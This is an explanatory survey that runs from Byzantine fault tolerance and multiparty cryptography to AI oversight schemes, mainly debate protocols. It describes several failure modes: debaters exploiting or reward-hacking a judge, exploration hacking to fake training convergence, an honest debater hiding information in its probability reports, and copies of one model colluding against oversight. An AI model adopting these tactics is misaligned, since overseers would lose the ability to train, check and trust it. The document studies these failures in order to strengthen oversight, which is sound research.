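# Honest-majority and bounded-adversary assumptions in AI oversight schemes

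## What it means to assume that enough participants are honest

Making an honest-majority assumption means assuming that more than half of the participants in a procedure follow its rules and are not trying to produce a wrong or harmful result. A bounded-adversary assumption limits how many dishonest participants an adversary controls, whether they can act together, how much the adversary can compute, or what it knows. Computer scientists have worked with such assumptions since around 1980, first for networks of unreliable machines and then in cryptography. The assumptions matter for artificial intelligence because people cannot directly check much of what AI systems now produce, so many proposals for supervising these systems add participants, usually more AI systems, and rely on some of them to be honest.

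Four kinds of proposal come up throughout. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who could not have found the answer alone decides between them. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. The designers of debate hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. In recursive oversight, people check a modest AI system, use it to help them check a stronger one, and repeat the process with still stronger systems. Trust in the final system therefore depends on every earlier check.

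In a committee of models, several models are given the same question or piece of work, and their answers are combined by a vote or a similar rule. The committee helps when sound answers outnumber bad ones, or when the rule lets a few sound members block a bad result. Untrusted monitoring uses a capable model, which may be dishonest, to check the work of another model, often a copy of itself. People consider it because the models they have better reason to trust tend to be weaker and may miss what a strong model hides.

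All four schemes fail if too many participants are dishonest or unable to do their job, and proposals often omit the threshold. The first exact threshold came from work that didn't involve AI.

### Three generals and one traitor

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport considered a set of processors that each hold a private value, such as a clock reading, and can only exchange messages in pairs. A few are faulty, but it isn't known which. The working processors must end up with identical lists of every processor's value, and the lists must be correct about the working ones. Averaging the values fails because a faulty clock can report different times to different neighbours, which then compute different averages. Three processors can't tolerate one fault, although Lamport recalls in a later note on the paper that people had generally assumed they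 could.

Two years later, Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) presented the problem as a story. A commanding general sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. A traitor may do anything, including telling different people different lies, and computer scientists have called such a participant Byzantine ever since.

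Take a commander, two lieutenants and one traitor somewhere among them, with messages that carry no signature.

- Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal.
- Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully passes on that he heard "retreat".

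Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell them apart and must attack in the second one too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, because the commander told him to. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things. Pease and colleagues proved that agreement is impossible even with an infinite number of rounds of messages. Requiring only rough agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, does not make the problem solvable either.

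The impossibility result for three generals with one traitor extends to larger groups. Suppose a method could cope with f traitors among 3f generals. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of f generals. One traitor among the three would account for at most f traitors in the larger group, so the method would solve the three-general case, which is impossible. The number of generals, n, must therefore exceed 3f, which means at least four generals for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three.

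Four generals are enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of his three reports. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and reach the same result. The number of messages grows quickly, however. By the formula that Lamport and colleagues give, a single order needs up to 120 messages for seven generals with two traitors, and up to 3,024 for ten with three.

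One traitor in three does so much damage because nobody can prove what he said. With signatures that nobody can forge, a commander who sends "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other convicts himself as soon as they compare papers. Loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are. (A vote on the values they have agreed about still needs a loyal majority, which is presumably why Lamport's note gives 2f + 1 processors as enough with signatures.)

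The bound also assumes that messages arrive, that the receiver knows who sent them, and that everyone notices when one is missing. It shows only that a suitable method exists. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found groups of language-model agents that failed to agree even when they were well within the range the bound implies is safe.

A bigger limitation is that the generals can agree on a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from getting the loyal generals to adopt one, but declined to define what makes a plan bad. They argued that a few traitors can change the result of a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". This assumes that loyal generals can recognise a good plan. When an overseer judges work it can barely follow, its ability to recognise good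 work is the main thing in doubt.

### The ladder of trust assumptions

Two thirds is only one of the fractions of participants that a system can assume to be honest. In *Proof of Stake*, a collection of essays on blockchains (shared ledgers that many separate parties maintain), Vitalik Buterin asks how many participants have to behave as expected, out of how many, from what motives, and how badly the system fails if they don't. We can rank assumptions by their answers to the first two questions. The table adds the generals to this ranking and calculates the numbers for a group of ten.

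| Who must be honest | Example | Dishonest participants tolerated out of ten | Chance that the condition holds if each is honest with probability 0.9, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular participant | The other party to a two-person payment channel, who can freeze the funds | Up to nine, but never the one that matters | 90% |
| At least one | Watchers who can prove to everyone that a claimed result is false | Nine | Over 99.99% |
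| More than half | The operators who maintain a blockchain | Four | 99.8% |
| More than two thirds | Generals with unsigned messages | Three | 98.7% |
| All | Holders of a secret split so that rebuilding it takes every piece | None | 35% |

The last column assumes that each participant's honesty is independent of the others'. If the ten are always honest together or dishonest together, every row in that column becomes 90%, and the nine extra participants make no difference.

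Buterin places trusting that "at least one" participant is honest much nearer to trusting nobody than to trusting a majority, because a user whose current counterpart disappears or turns bad can switch to another. That seems right for his examples, but it depends on the one honest participant being able to prove its case. For instance, a participant who finds a false computation can publish a proof that any computer will confirm. But if the participant has only an opinion and the system counts opinions, the other participants can outvote it nine to one, so the system again depends on an honest majority.

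Real systems rely on several conditions at once. *Trust-efficient design*, a note from the blockchain project Arbitrum, recommends that two components rely on the same parties when a failure of either would be equally harmful. If two independent conditions each hold with probability 0.95, both hold only about 90% of the time, whereas a single condition shared by both components holds 95% of the time. The advice reverses when the second component is a backup for the first, because a backup that relies on the same parties fails when they do.

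### What an honest majority buys in cryptography

Cryptographers have the most detailed account of what changes when a majority is honest. It comes from secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute something from their private inputs, such as an average salary, without showing those inputs to one another. Security is judged against an imaginary trusted outsider who collects the inputs and hands back the results. Lindell (2021), in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, lists what such an outsider would provide: privacy, correct results, inputs chosen independently, fairness (the corrupted parties get their output only if the honest ones do) and guaranteed output, meaning nobody can stop the honest parties from getting their result.

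With an honest majority, parties can have secrecy and guaranteed output without a trusted outsider. The basic tool is secret sharing. To share a secret number among five parties, a dealer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each party one point on it. Three points determine a parabola, so any three parties can recover the secret. Two points leave every possible secret equally likely, so if at most two parties are corrupt, they learn nothing, and the honest parties can rebuild the secret without them. (Full protocols also need checks against parties who hand in false points.) If three are corrupt, they can recover the secret and the two honest parties can't rebuild it by themselves, so both secrecy and guaranteed output are lost.

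The one-third bound also appears in Lindell's thresholds for full security. Full security requires that fewer than a third of the parties be corrupt if they have only private lines to one another, or fewer than half if they also have a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone hears the same thing. The limit is higher with broadcast because a traitor can no longer tell different people different things.

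Without an honest majority, a protocol can still provide privacy and correct results against any number of corrupt participants, but it loses fairness and guaranteed output. One malicious party can then halt the computation, possibly after seeing its own result, much as if any single voter could disrupt an election (Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues, 2006, *On Combining Privacy with Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*). Some of the protocols in Broadbent and Tapp's *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (2007) have the same weakness, though they protect inputs however many participants are corrupt. According to *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2010), Cleve proved that fairness in general requires an honest majority. Even in a coin-tossing protocol with r rounds, a cheater can bias the toss by an amount on the order of 1/r,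 so adding rounds reduces the bias but never eliminates it.

A designer unsure whether the majority is honest would like one protocol that gives full security if it is and still protects everyone's secrets if it isn't. Ishai and colleagues show that this is possible for any one-off computation, provided that a corrupt majority would follow the protocol and only try to learn secrets from what it sees. It is impossible for tasks that run in stages. Suppose a secret must stay safe even if all parties but one are corrupt. Those parties must then be unable to rebuild it together, so they also can't rebuild it when they are honest and the last party refuses to take part. More generally, if a group can carry on without an uncooperative member, it can also do harm over a member's objection.

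### Four ways to bound an adversary

All these results treat the dishonest participants as if a single adversary controlled them and chose their worst joint behaviour. Such an adversary need not exist, because a scheme that withstands the worst case also withstands every milder one, including ordinary malfunction.

The thresholds limit how many participants can be dishonest, to at most f out of n. Limits on the adversary's computing power are a separate assumption. Signatures work because forging one would take more computation than the adversary has, or more luck than it can expect. Protocols with an honest majority can do without this kind of assumption if participants have private channels and a broadcast channel, but general protocols for a dishonest majority have to rely on cryptographic problems that are widely believed, though not proved, to be hard.

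In the classical theory, one-third and one-half thresholds of this kind already allow for perfect coordination among dishonest participants. Lamport and colleagues, for example, let traitors forge one another's signatures precisely so that they can collude. A scheme that works only if its dishonest participants act separately therefore relies on an assumption that these network protocols never needed.

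The remaining bound is on what the adversary knows, and here too it is usually assumed to have a lot. In a University of Washington lecture on Byzantine fault tolerance, the attacker knows the protocol that the honest servers are running and can delay and reorder messages to all of them. The only thing the attacker cannot do is forge their signatures. The timing of the adversary's choices also matters. Lindell distinguishes adversaries who choose in advance which parties to corrupt from those who choose after watching the procedure unfold, who are harder to withstand.

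Cryptographers sometimes also assume limits on how dishonest participants behave. Lindell's "covert" adversary will cheat, but each attempt has a known chance of being detected. This assumption suits settings where the penalty for being caught is large enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but it offers little protection against a participant who needs to succeed only once.

### Honest, competent, and able to finish

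"Honest" combines several conditions in these statements. Arbitrum describes the word as shorthand for wanting to do right, being able to, and taking the trouble. The difference between wanting to do right and being able to hardly matters for a processor copying a number, but it matters a great deal for a model judging a legal argument or a long piece of code, so "honest" and "competent" need separate meanings. An honest participant follows the rules and is not trying to produce a wrong or harmful result. A competent participant can give the right answer, or spot the flaw, when it tries.

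He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, describe a case in which several AI validators receive a request to give a software account the power to change a live system. Each validator proves its identity, reads the same evidence, signs properly and answers on time. Enough of them approve, and the change breaches a boundary that the system was supposed to protect. No validator has broken a rule, but they can all be wrong together because they may share training data, tools or prompts. Classical protocols exclude this case by assuming that every machine outside the faulty set applies the rules correctly.

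A related problem is that even perfect cryptography can't stop participants from entering false inputs. In Lindell's example, two people want to learn which of them earns more without revealing their salaries. One of them can enter an enormous false figure and follow the protocol exactly from then on, and the protocol will correctly compute its answer from that figure.

The other distinction is between safety and liveness failures. Buterin defines a safety failure as an event that the system was meant to prevent, and a liveness failure as a temporary inability to do something the user wants. Preventing one can take quite a different number of honest participants from preventing the other. For example, rebuilding the secret in the table's last row takes all ten holders, but keeping it hidden takes only one who refuses to hand over a piece.

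Requiring more votes for approval makes conflicting decisions less likely, but makes it easier for a few members to block any decision. Suppose a committee of ten needs seven signatures to approve a decision, and three members are dishonest. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one honest member belongs to both and will not sign conflicting decisions. The seven honest members can also approve a decision without the other three. Many modern protocols require fewer than one-third of participants to be dishonest for the same reasons.

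When honest members can make mistakes, the group is better protected against approving a bad decision than against failing to approve a good one. The three dishonest members must fool four honest ones to push through a bad decision, but they can block a good one if just one honest member hesitates. He and Yu therefore keep separate allowances for honest participants who endorse something invalid and for those whose support fails to arrive.

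A designer can lean towards safety by having the scheme abstain (give no output) unless nearly everyone agrees. Whether this is a good choice depends on how much harm a delay would cause. A payment can usually wait a day for approval, but an AI system that has to respond to an attack in progress can't wait. A committee that abstains on every hard question also returns those questions to the people who couldn't answer them.

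### Where the fractions come from

The theorems assume, without proving, that fewer than a third of the participants are dishonest. Any reason to believe this has to come from how people build and run the system.

In computer networks, the reasons for assuming that enough participants are honest are fairly concrete. Chips burn out for unrelated reasons, so an engineer can estimate how often three out of ten will fail in the same hour. Attacks are harder to predict because attackers choose their targets. The standard remedy is to give each machine its own administrator, passwords, operating system and software version, so that breaking into one is little help with the next. Blockchains also rely on financial incentives and large numbers of participants. Buterin thinks a majority assumption is much more credible when the operators are many and widely spread than when a few dominate. For votes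 on how to run a system, he suggests that users who break away after a ruinous decision destroy the coins used to vote for it.

These reasons have known weaknesses. A 2020 review of Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, the 1999 protocol from which most later ones descend, notes that writing several versions of the same software is difficult and does not always work. Developers tend to make similar mistakes, so even careful efforts to separate the machines never made them fully independent.

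Running ten copies of a model on ten machines, with ten administrators, protects against a broken machine or a stolen password, but not against a fault in the model itself. All ten copies use the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, so if training has made one copy dishonest, it has probably made the others dishonest too. The number of dishonest participants is then likely to be close to none or close to all, and it makes little difference whether the scheme can tolerate three or four. Models from different developers are more independent than copies, but they may have learned from much of the same text, and knowing which organisations built them is not enough to tell how independent they are.

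## Debate: one honest and equally able debater out of two

Two copies of a model that debate each other face the problem just described, since they may be honest together or dishonest together. People who favour debate answer that its rules are supposed to make honesty the way to win, so the scheme doesn't rely on either copy being honest by nature. This answer isn't available for a committee.

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The winner of each debate earns a reward, which reinforces the behaviour that won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a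 particular input. The coder traces the function through that input, and the reviewer disputes a single step, saying that a library call doesn't behave as the coder described. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can then settle the debate by checking a version number, without understanding the whole change.

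### What the theorems guarantee

Computer scientists state the guarantee for questions with a yes-or-no answer. Call the debaters Alice, who argues for yes, and Bob, who argues for no. The judge applies fixed rules and can consult human judgment a limited number of times. In the definition used by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a set of rules (a protocol) works if it meets two conditions:

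- Alice has an honest strategy such that, whenever the right answer is yes, and whatever strategy Bob uses, the judge rules yes with a probability above one half.
- Bob has an honest strategy such that, whenever the right answer is no, and whatever strategy Alice uses, the judge rules yes with a probability below one half.

The order of the quantifiers matters. In rock-paper-scissors, for every move there is another that beats it, but no move beats all the others. The definition requires the stronger condition, a single strategy that beats every opponent. In a debate of several rounds, this becomes a chain, which *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) states in full: for every opening by the dishonest debater there is an honest reply, such that for every next move there is another honest reply, and so on until the judge rules correctly.

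This is a claim about the game, like the claim that White can force a win from a certain chess position. It holds regardless of who is playing, and it doesn't imply that a particular player will find the winning moves. "Honest" here refers to a strategy. The definition requires only that honesty wins, so lies can still win against a weak opponent.

A developer who wants truthful answers from a trained system therefore needs several further premises.

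- One debater's gain must be the other's loss, and neither may care much about anything except winning.
- Training must reach an equilibrium of the game, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own.
- The debater with the truth on its side must be able to carry out the honest strategy. People usually put this as the two debaters being equally able, although the exact requirement differs a good deal between protocols.
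- The debaters must not collude.

Opposed rewards alone don't guarantee the second premise. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the debaters' messages carry no information about the right answer. It can arise when the verdict depends only on the judge's starting information and what the debaters say. The truth then has no effect of its own on who wins, so both debaters can end up sending uninformative messages, with neither able to gain by changing strategy. The protocols below make this less likely because the judge compares at least one specific claim with a human judgment, and a false claim can lose on that comparison.

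### Whether debate assumes an honest debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models with the same computational abilities, proper incentives to argue against each other, and one of the two telling the truth. They doubt that these conditions are realistic. Truthfulness worries them most, and they cite a point that Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already conceded: debate hinges on its being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which may or may not hold in a given setting. (Their own proposal drops the second debater and has a single system prove its answer to the judge.)

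Defenders of debate reply that the theorems assume debaters are capable but don't require them to be well-meaning. A debater only has to try to win, and need not be given the goal of finding the truth, because telling the truth is the winning strategy in the game.

The reply is correct about the theorems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and explicitly do not assume that they will report those predictions truthfully. But the condition that Chen and colleagues describe applies again as soon as anyone relies on a particular verdict. Each half of the guarantee assumes that one debater plays the honest strategy, so the guarantee doesn't apply if neither does. The defenders say that training has to produce honesty, and they accept that what training finds in practice can differ from the equilibrium. So the dispute is mostly about whether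 training will produce an honest debater, which can't be settled by the theorems.

### How able the honest debater has to be

In their 2018 proposal, Irving, Christiano and Amodei put no limit on the debaters' computing power. They proved that two unlimited debaters could lead a judge with modest computing power to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

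The judge needs to read very little in such a debate. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the output of a circuit with about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If she has lied about the result, at least one gate's stated output doesn't follow from its stated inputs, and Bob points to that gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 20 bits, and three more bits for the gate's two inputs and its output. The formula in *Debate is efficient with your time* also gives 23 bits as enough, and doubling the size of the circuit adds only one.

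Bob still has to find the bad gate, which he can always do with unlimited computing power. Real models have limited computing power, so an honest debater that could win only by searching through every possible solution would lose in practice, even if a theorem proves that it would win with unlimited power.

In 2020, Beth Barnes described the resulting difficulty as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so that one part is false and neither debater can find out which. In her example, Alice and Bob debate whether a number is prime. The number is the product of two very large primes, so a quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows from the quick test that she is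 lying somewhere. To win, he has to pick a range that contains a factor, but he can't tell which ranges do, and if he picks a wrong one, Alice can defend it truthfully.

Making the debaters equally able doesn't help, because Alice can't find the factor either. She could easily construct the argument, but neither debater can refute it. Obfuscation also occurs outside number theory. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose spontaneously in Barnes's earlier debate experiments.

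Doubly-efficient debate, the 2024 protocol, removes the problem by making Alice write out her whole computation, one step at a time. For a task that takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, while the opponent may have unlimited computing power. Where a step involves human judgment, which can vary from one occasion to the next, Alice states the probability of each answer, and the two debaters jointly generate a random number to choose one. Bob can stop her at any step and dispute the probability she stated, and the judge then examines only that step. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with T.

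*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out a version of the protocol in which settling one disputed step still takes 192 × d² × log 100 samples, where d is at least 150. If the step is a human judgment, people would have to answer the same question millions of times. Constants in proofs are often loose, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

The larger burden falls on the debaters, who must produce the entire argument in steps that a person could in principle judge. For the software example, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Recursive debate was attractive because it explored only the disputed part of the argument.

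### Letting the challenger be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first described in 2025, goes back to recursion. Alice still breaks her claim into sub-claims, but Bob now estimates how probable each one is instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to choose a sub-claim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

In the prime-number case, suppose Alice splits the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges, and Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. Alice must show that one of those figures is wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can do little better than guess. The range she picks probably doesn't contain the factor, which means Bob's figure was off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range in the same way, he is off by about one percentage point. Her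 reward depends on the size of his error, so she earns very little, and Bob now wins when nobody can locate the flaw.

An honest Alice must be able to answer every sub-question in her own breakdown, and the breakdown must be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims only slightly change the conclusion. If both conditions hold, she beats any Bob, however powerful. An honest Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on how much more grows eightfold with each additional sub-claim per round, so with ten sub-claims it includes a factor of about a billion. The protocol is meant for breakdowns into a few parts at a time.

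Stability affects only whether the protocol is useful. If Alice's argument is unstable, an honest Bob can defeat it whether it is false or true. Some correct answers will lose because no robust argument for them is available, and the user will get a refusal instead of the correct answer.

The proof contained an error for about a year. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their July 2026 revision that the original definition of stability used the wrong kind of probabilities, which invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers who had not co-written the first version found and fixed the error.

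### Arguments that can survive a few false parts

Those three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen have since replaced the protocol with a simpler one. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice again breaks her claim into parts. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case she loses immediately, or selects one part at random for further debate.

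In their example, an AI system defends a statistical assumption in a piece of social science. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers in the field are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds meet this condition. Suppose there are twelve papers and she names eight. If her conclusion is false, at most six papers meet the condition, so she has misreported at least two of her eight. Bob picks one of the eight at random and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a misreported one. This minimum is the same for twelve thousand papers. Sixteen independent picks would catch her about 99% of the time.

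Now suppose Alice says 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. One misreported paper can reverse the majority, so Bob may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the lie by checking one of the 50 at random. To be certain, he must check them all. The new protocol lets him reject such a fragile argument. That seems reasonable when each paper's soundness depends on fuzzy human judgment, since nobody should trust a conclusion that one misjudged paper can overturn.

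Both cases depend on the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight that meets these conditions. Using weights that achieve this minimum, Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

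If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her misreported sub-claims would reverse it, so they form a sensitive block and their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. With eight supporting papers out of twelve, every sensitive block contains at least two of the eight, so a weight of one half on each is enough and ρ is 4. With 50 out of 99, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. For an argument in which all n steps have to be right, such as a mathematical proof, ρ is n. Long chains of strict deduction are therefore the worst case for this kind of debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing them to proof-checking software instead.

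The selected sub-claim may itself be too hard for a person to judge, so the process repeats for d levels in all. Bob has to pick a false sub-claim at every level, so his overall chance of success is at least 1/ρᵈ, and catching a lie takes on the order of ρᵈ debates. With ρ = 4 and five levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, and about 4,700 debates would give a 99% chance. Checking every branch would take far more work, because a tree with 99 sub-claims at each of five levels has about 9.5 billion end points. With ρ = 50, however, even the random method needs hundreds of millions of debates.

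Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can consult but not look inside. Even if Bob is honest and the judge sees the whole tree of sub-claims, reliably telling a true conclusion from a false one takes a number of human judgments proportional to ρᵈ, where ρ is the sensitivity at each level. Doing better requires less sensitive arguments or some knowledge of how people judge.

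Bob only has to understand how the parts support the conclusion, do a calculation, and pick a sub-claim at random. He no longer needs to know which sub-claim is false, or even to be good at the subject. But the scheme still depends on his honesty, because a dishonest Bob who can recognise the true sub-claims can keep choosing those, so that no round exposes Alice's lie. If the parts combine by a simple rule such as a majority vote, the judge could presumably do the calculation and the random draw instead, and protection against false answers would then no longer depend on a second debater being honest. Whether this is practical for more complicated arguments depends on how hard the calculation becomes.

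### One winning strategy, or a reply to each opponent

Prover-estimator debate and its successor handle the same class of problems but give an honest Bob different guarantees. In the newer protocol, honest play is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, for every strategy a dishonest Alice commits to, Bob has some strategy that does well against it, but the right one depends on Alice's, as in rock-paper-scissors. This is called a Stackelberg guarantee, after a model in which a leader commits first and a follower responds.

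The difference matters for training, in which both debaters keep changing. A Bob who has learned to beat an earlier version of Alice may lose to the current one. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, without giving a practical way to find him. It constructs Bob through a series of corrections that require the right answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because obtaining those answers would take an exponential amount of computing.

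Prover-estimator debate's guarantee also holds on average over many questions, while the newer protocol's holds for each question. With only an average guarantee, a dishonest Alice can save her few successful lies for the questions where they do the most damage.

| Protocol | What the honest debater must be able to do | Limit on the dishonest debater | Form of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Solve very hard problems and find the flawed part | None | One strategy beats every opponent |
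| Doubly-efficient debate (2024) | Carry out the whole computation and write it down | None | One strategy beats every opponent |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025, corrected 2026) | Alice: answer all her sub-questions, using a stable breakdown. Bob: compute more than Alice | None on Bob; Alice must have less computing power than Bob | Alice has one strategy for every Bob; Bob has a reply to each Alice, good on average |
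| Sensitivity-based debate (2026) | Alice: as above. Bob: calculate which parts matter and pick at random | None | One strategy beats every opponent, over about ρᵈ debates |

None of the rows requires two equally able debaters. "Equally able" is shorthand for conditions that can be weaker than equality, as in doubly-efficient debate, or stronger, as for Bob in prover-estimator debate.

### What a safety case would have to show

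The most complete list of what debate requires comes from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, which sketched a safety case in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The use here is an AI agent that does AI research inside an offline data centre. It works for perhaps twelve hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, and then its developers reset the data centre. They would have to defend four claims:

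1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, and a global one, so that neither debater could do much better with a completely different strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction doesn't rise once the system is in use, because debates and retraining continue.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

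The second claim depends on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, on stable questions, and on human judgments that are accurate enough. For the fourth claim, UK AISI treats every remaining error as if a highly competent schemer had chosen it. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% makes about ten bad ones. If ten well-chosen bad actions could ruin the research, the claim fails, so the sketch covers only low-stakes uses, where no small number of actions can do great harm.

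The first claim has the largest gap. A model might never try certain winning arguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, a tactic researchers call *exploration hacking*. This would look like convergence, because rewards would level off and neither debater would seem able to improve. Ruling it out requires evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards, and UK AISI doesn't know how to get that evidence reliably. It suggests, among other things, freezing Alice and training Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding much back. UK AISI also left the evidence for stability blank and says the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques".

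The later sensitivity-based protocol helps with the second claim. It replaces a reply tailored to each opponent with a single honest strategy, and extends the guarantee from the average question to every question. It still requires low sensitivity, and it doesn't prevent exploration hacking, because the theorem shows only that a best strategy exists, not that a debater will play it.

### If both debaters are dishonest

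In the sensitivity-based protocol, Alice chooses her own answer. If she is honest, she wins with the right answer whatever Bob does. If she gives a wrong answer, an honest Bob can catch her over enough debates. So this protocol needs at least one honest debater, who can be either Alice or Bob. When the rules assign sides in advance, the condition is stricter because the honest debater must be on the correct side, and nobody knows beforehand which side that is.

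Neither half of the guarantee covers two dishonest debaters. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, if Bob never disputes a step, Alice's final answer stands. This may be worse for the judge than seeing no debate, because Bob's silence looks like confirmation.

The risk from two dishonest debaters depends on what "dishonest" means. Two debaters who care only about winning aren't a problem in theory, because each has an incentive to expose the other. If their rewards always add up to the same total, they also can't both gain reward by making a deal. The danger arises when both value the same outcome more than the reward. Two copies of one model could easily be in that position, and the second debater would then add no protection.

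### Correct verdicts and other aims

An honest debater can also pursue a purpose of its own while the judge still reaches the correct verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that many different sets of true statements can win the same debate. The debater can therefore choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order to suit that purpose.

They demonstrate this with doubly-efficient debate. At each step Alice reports a probability, and in a dispute the judge rules against her only if the report is off by at least 1/(4d). With d = 150, that allows an error of almost 0.17 percentage points. Within that margin, Alice can shift her reports up or down to convey information unrelated to the debate. The information conveyed per round grows with the square of the shift, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If she halves the shift, she needs four times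 as many rounds to convey the same amount, and a long computation has enough of them.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have Bob test for discrepancies that persist over a window of several rounds. This narrows what Alice can do undetected and gives the judge more work, but it doesn't guarantee that the transcript carries no hidden information. Their result comes from a mathematical model of one protocol, so it shows that a debater could hide information this way, not that any trained model does. Even the possibility complicates a safety argument, because a proof that verdicts are correct doesn't cover what else a person comes to believe after reading thousands of debates.

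### Experiments with unequal debaters

Much recent experimental work uses the same model for both debaters and a weaker judge. This tests the gap in ability between judge and debaters more than any gap between the two debaters, although two copies of the same model can still be unequal opponents.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both debate roles on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker model judged. If six of eight sampled verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In preliminary runs Bob soon won on almost every problem, because long critiques swayed the judge and Bob learned to write longer ones. Both roles had the same weights and knowledge, but the critic's role gave more scope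 for exploiting the judge.

Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance. Debate then reached an accuracy of 74.7% on problems held out from training, against 72.6% for a model that the same judge rewarded without hearing a critic. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. The gain of two percentage points is modest, but the critic mattered more later in training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, while the model trained without one learned to get wrong solutions past the judge, so its reward rose as its accuracy fell. The word limit can also stop Bob from explaining a real error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

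The same experiments offer some support for the view that debate doesn't depend on the model having good aims. When prompts told the model to behave in a misaligned way, training overrode the prompts and accuracy still rose, by more with debate than without it. This is only somewhat encouraging, because a prompt is a weak stand-in for an aim that a model has acquired in training and might protect.

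*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how able the critic has to be, using five pairings of a stronger debater model with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference and was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked less once a critic had spoken, and treated its view as testimony. An honest critic can therefore be useless if it is no better than the judge at spotting errors. However, the study covered only five pairings, and the three successes also involved the most capable models, so general ability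 may explain part of the pattern.

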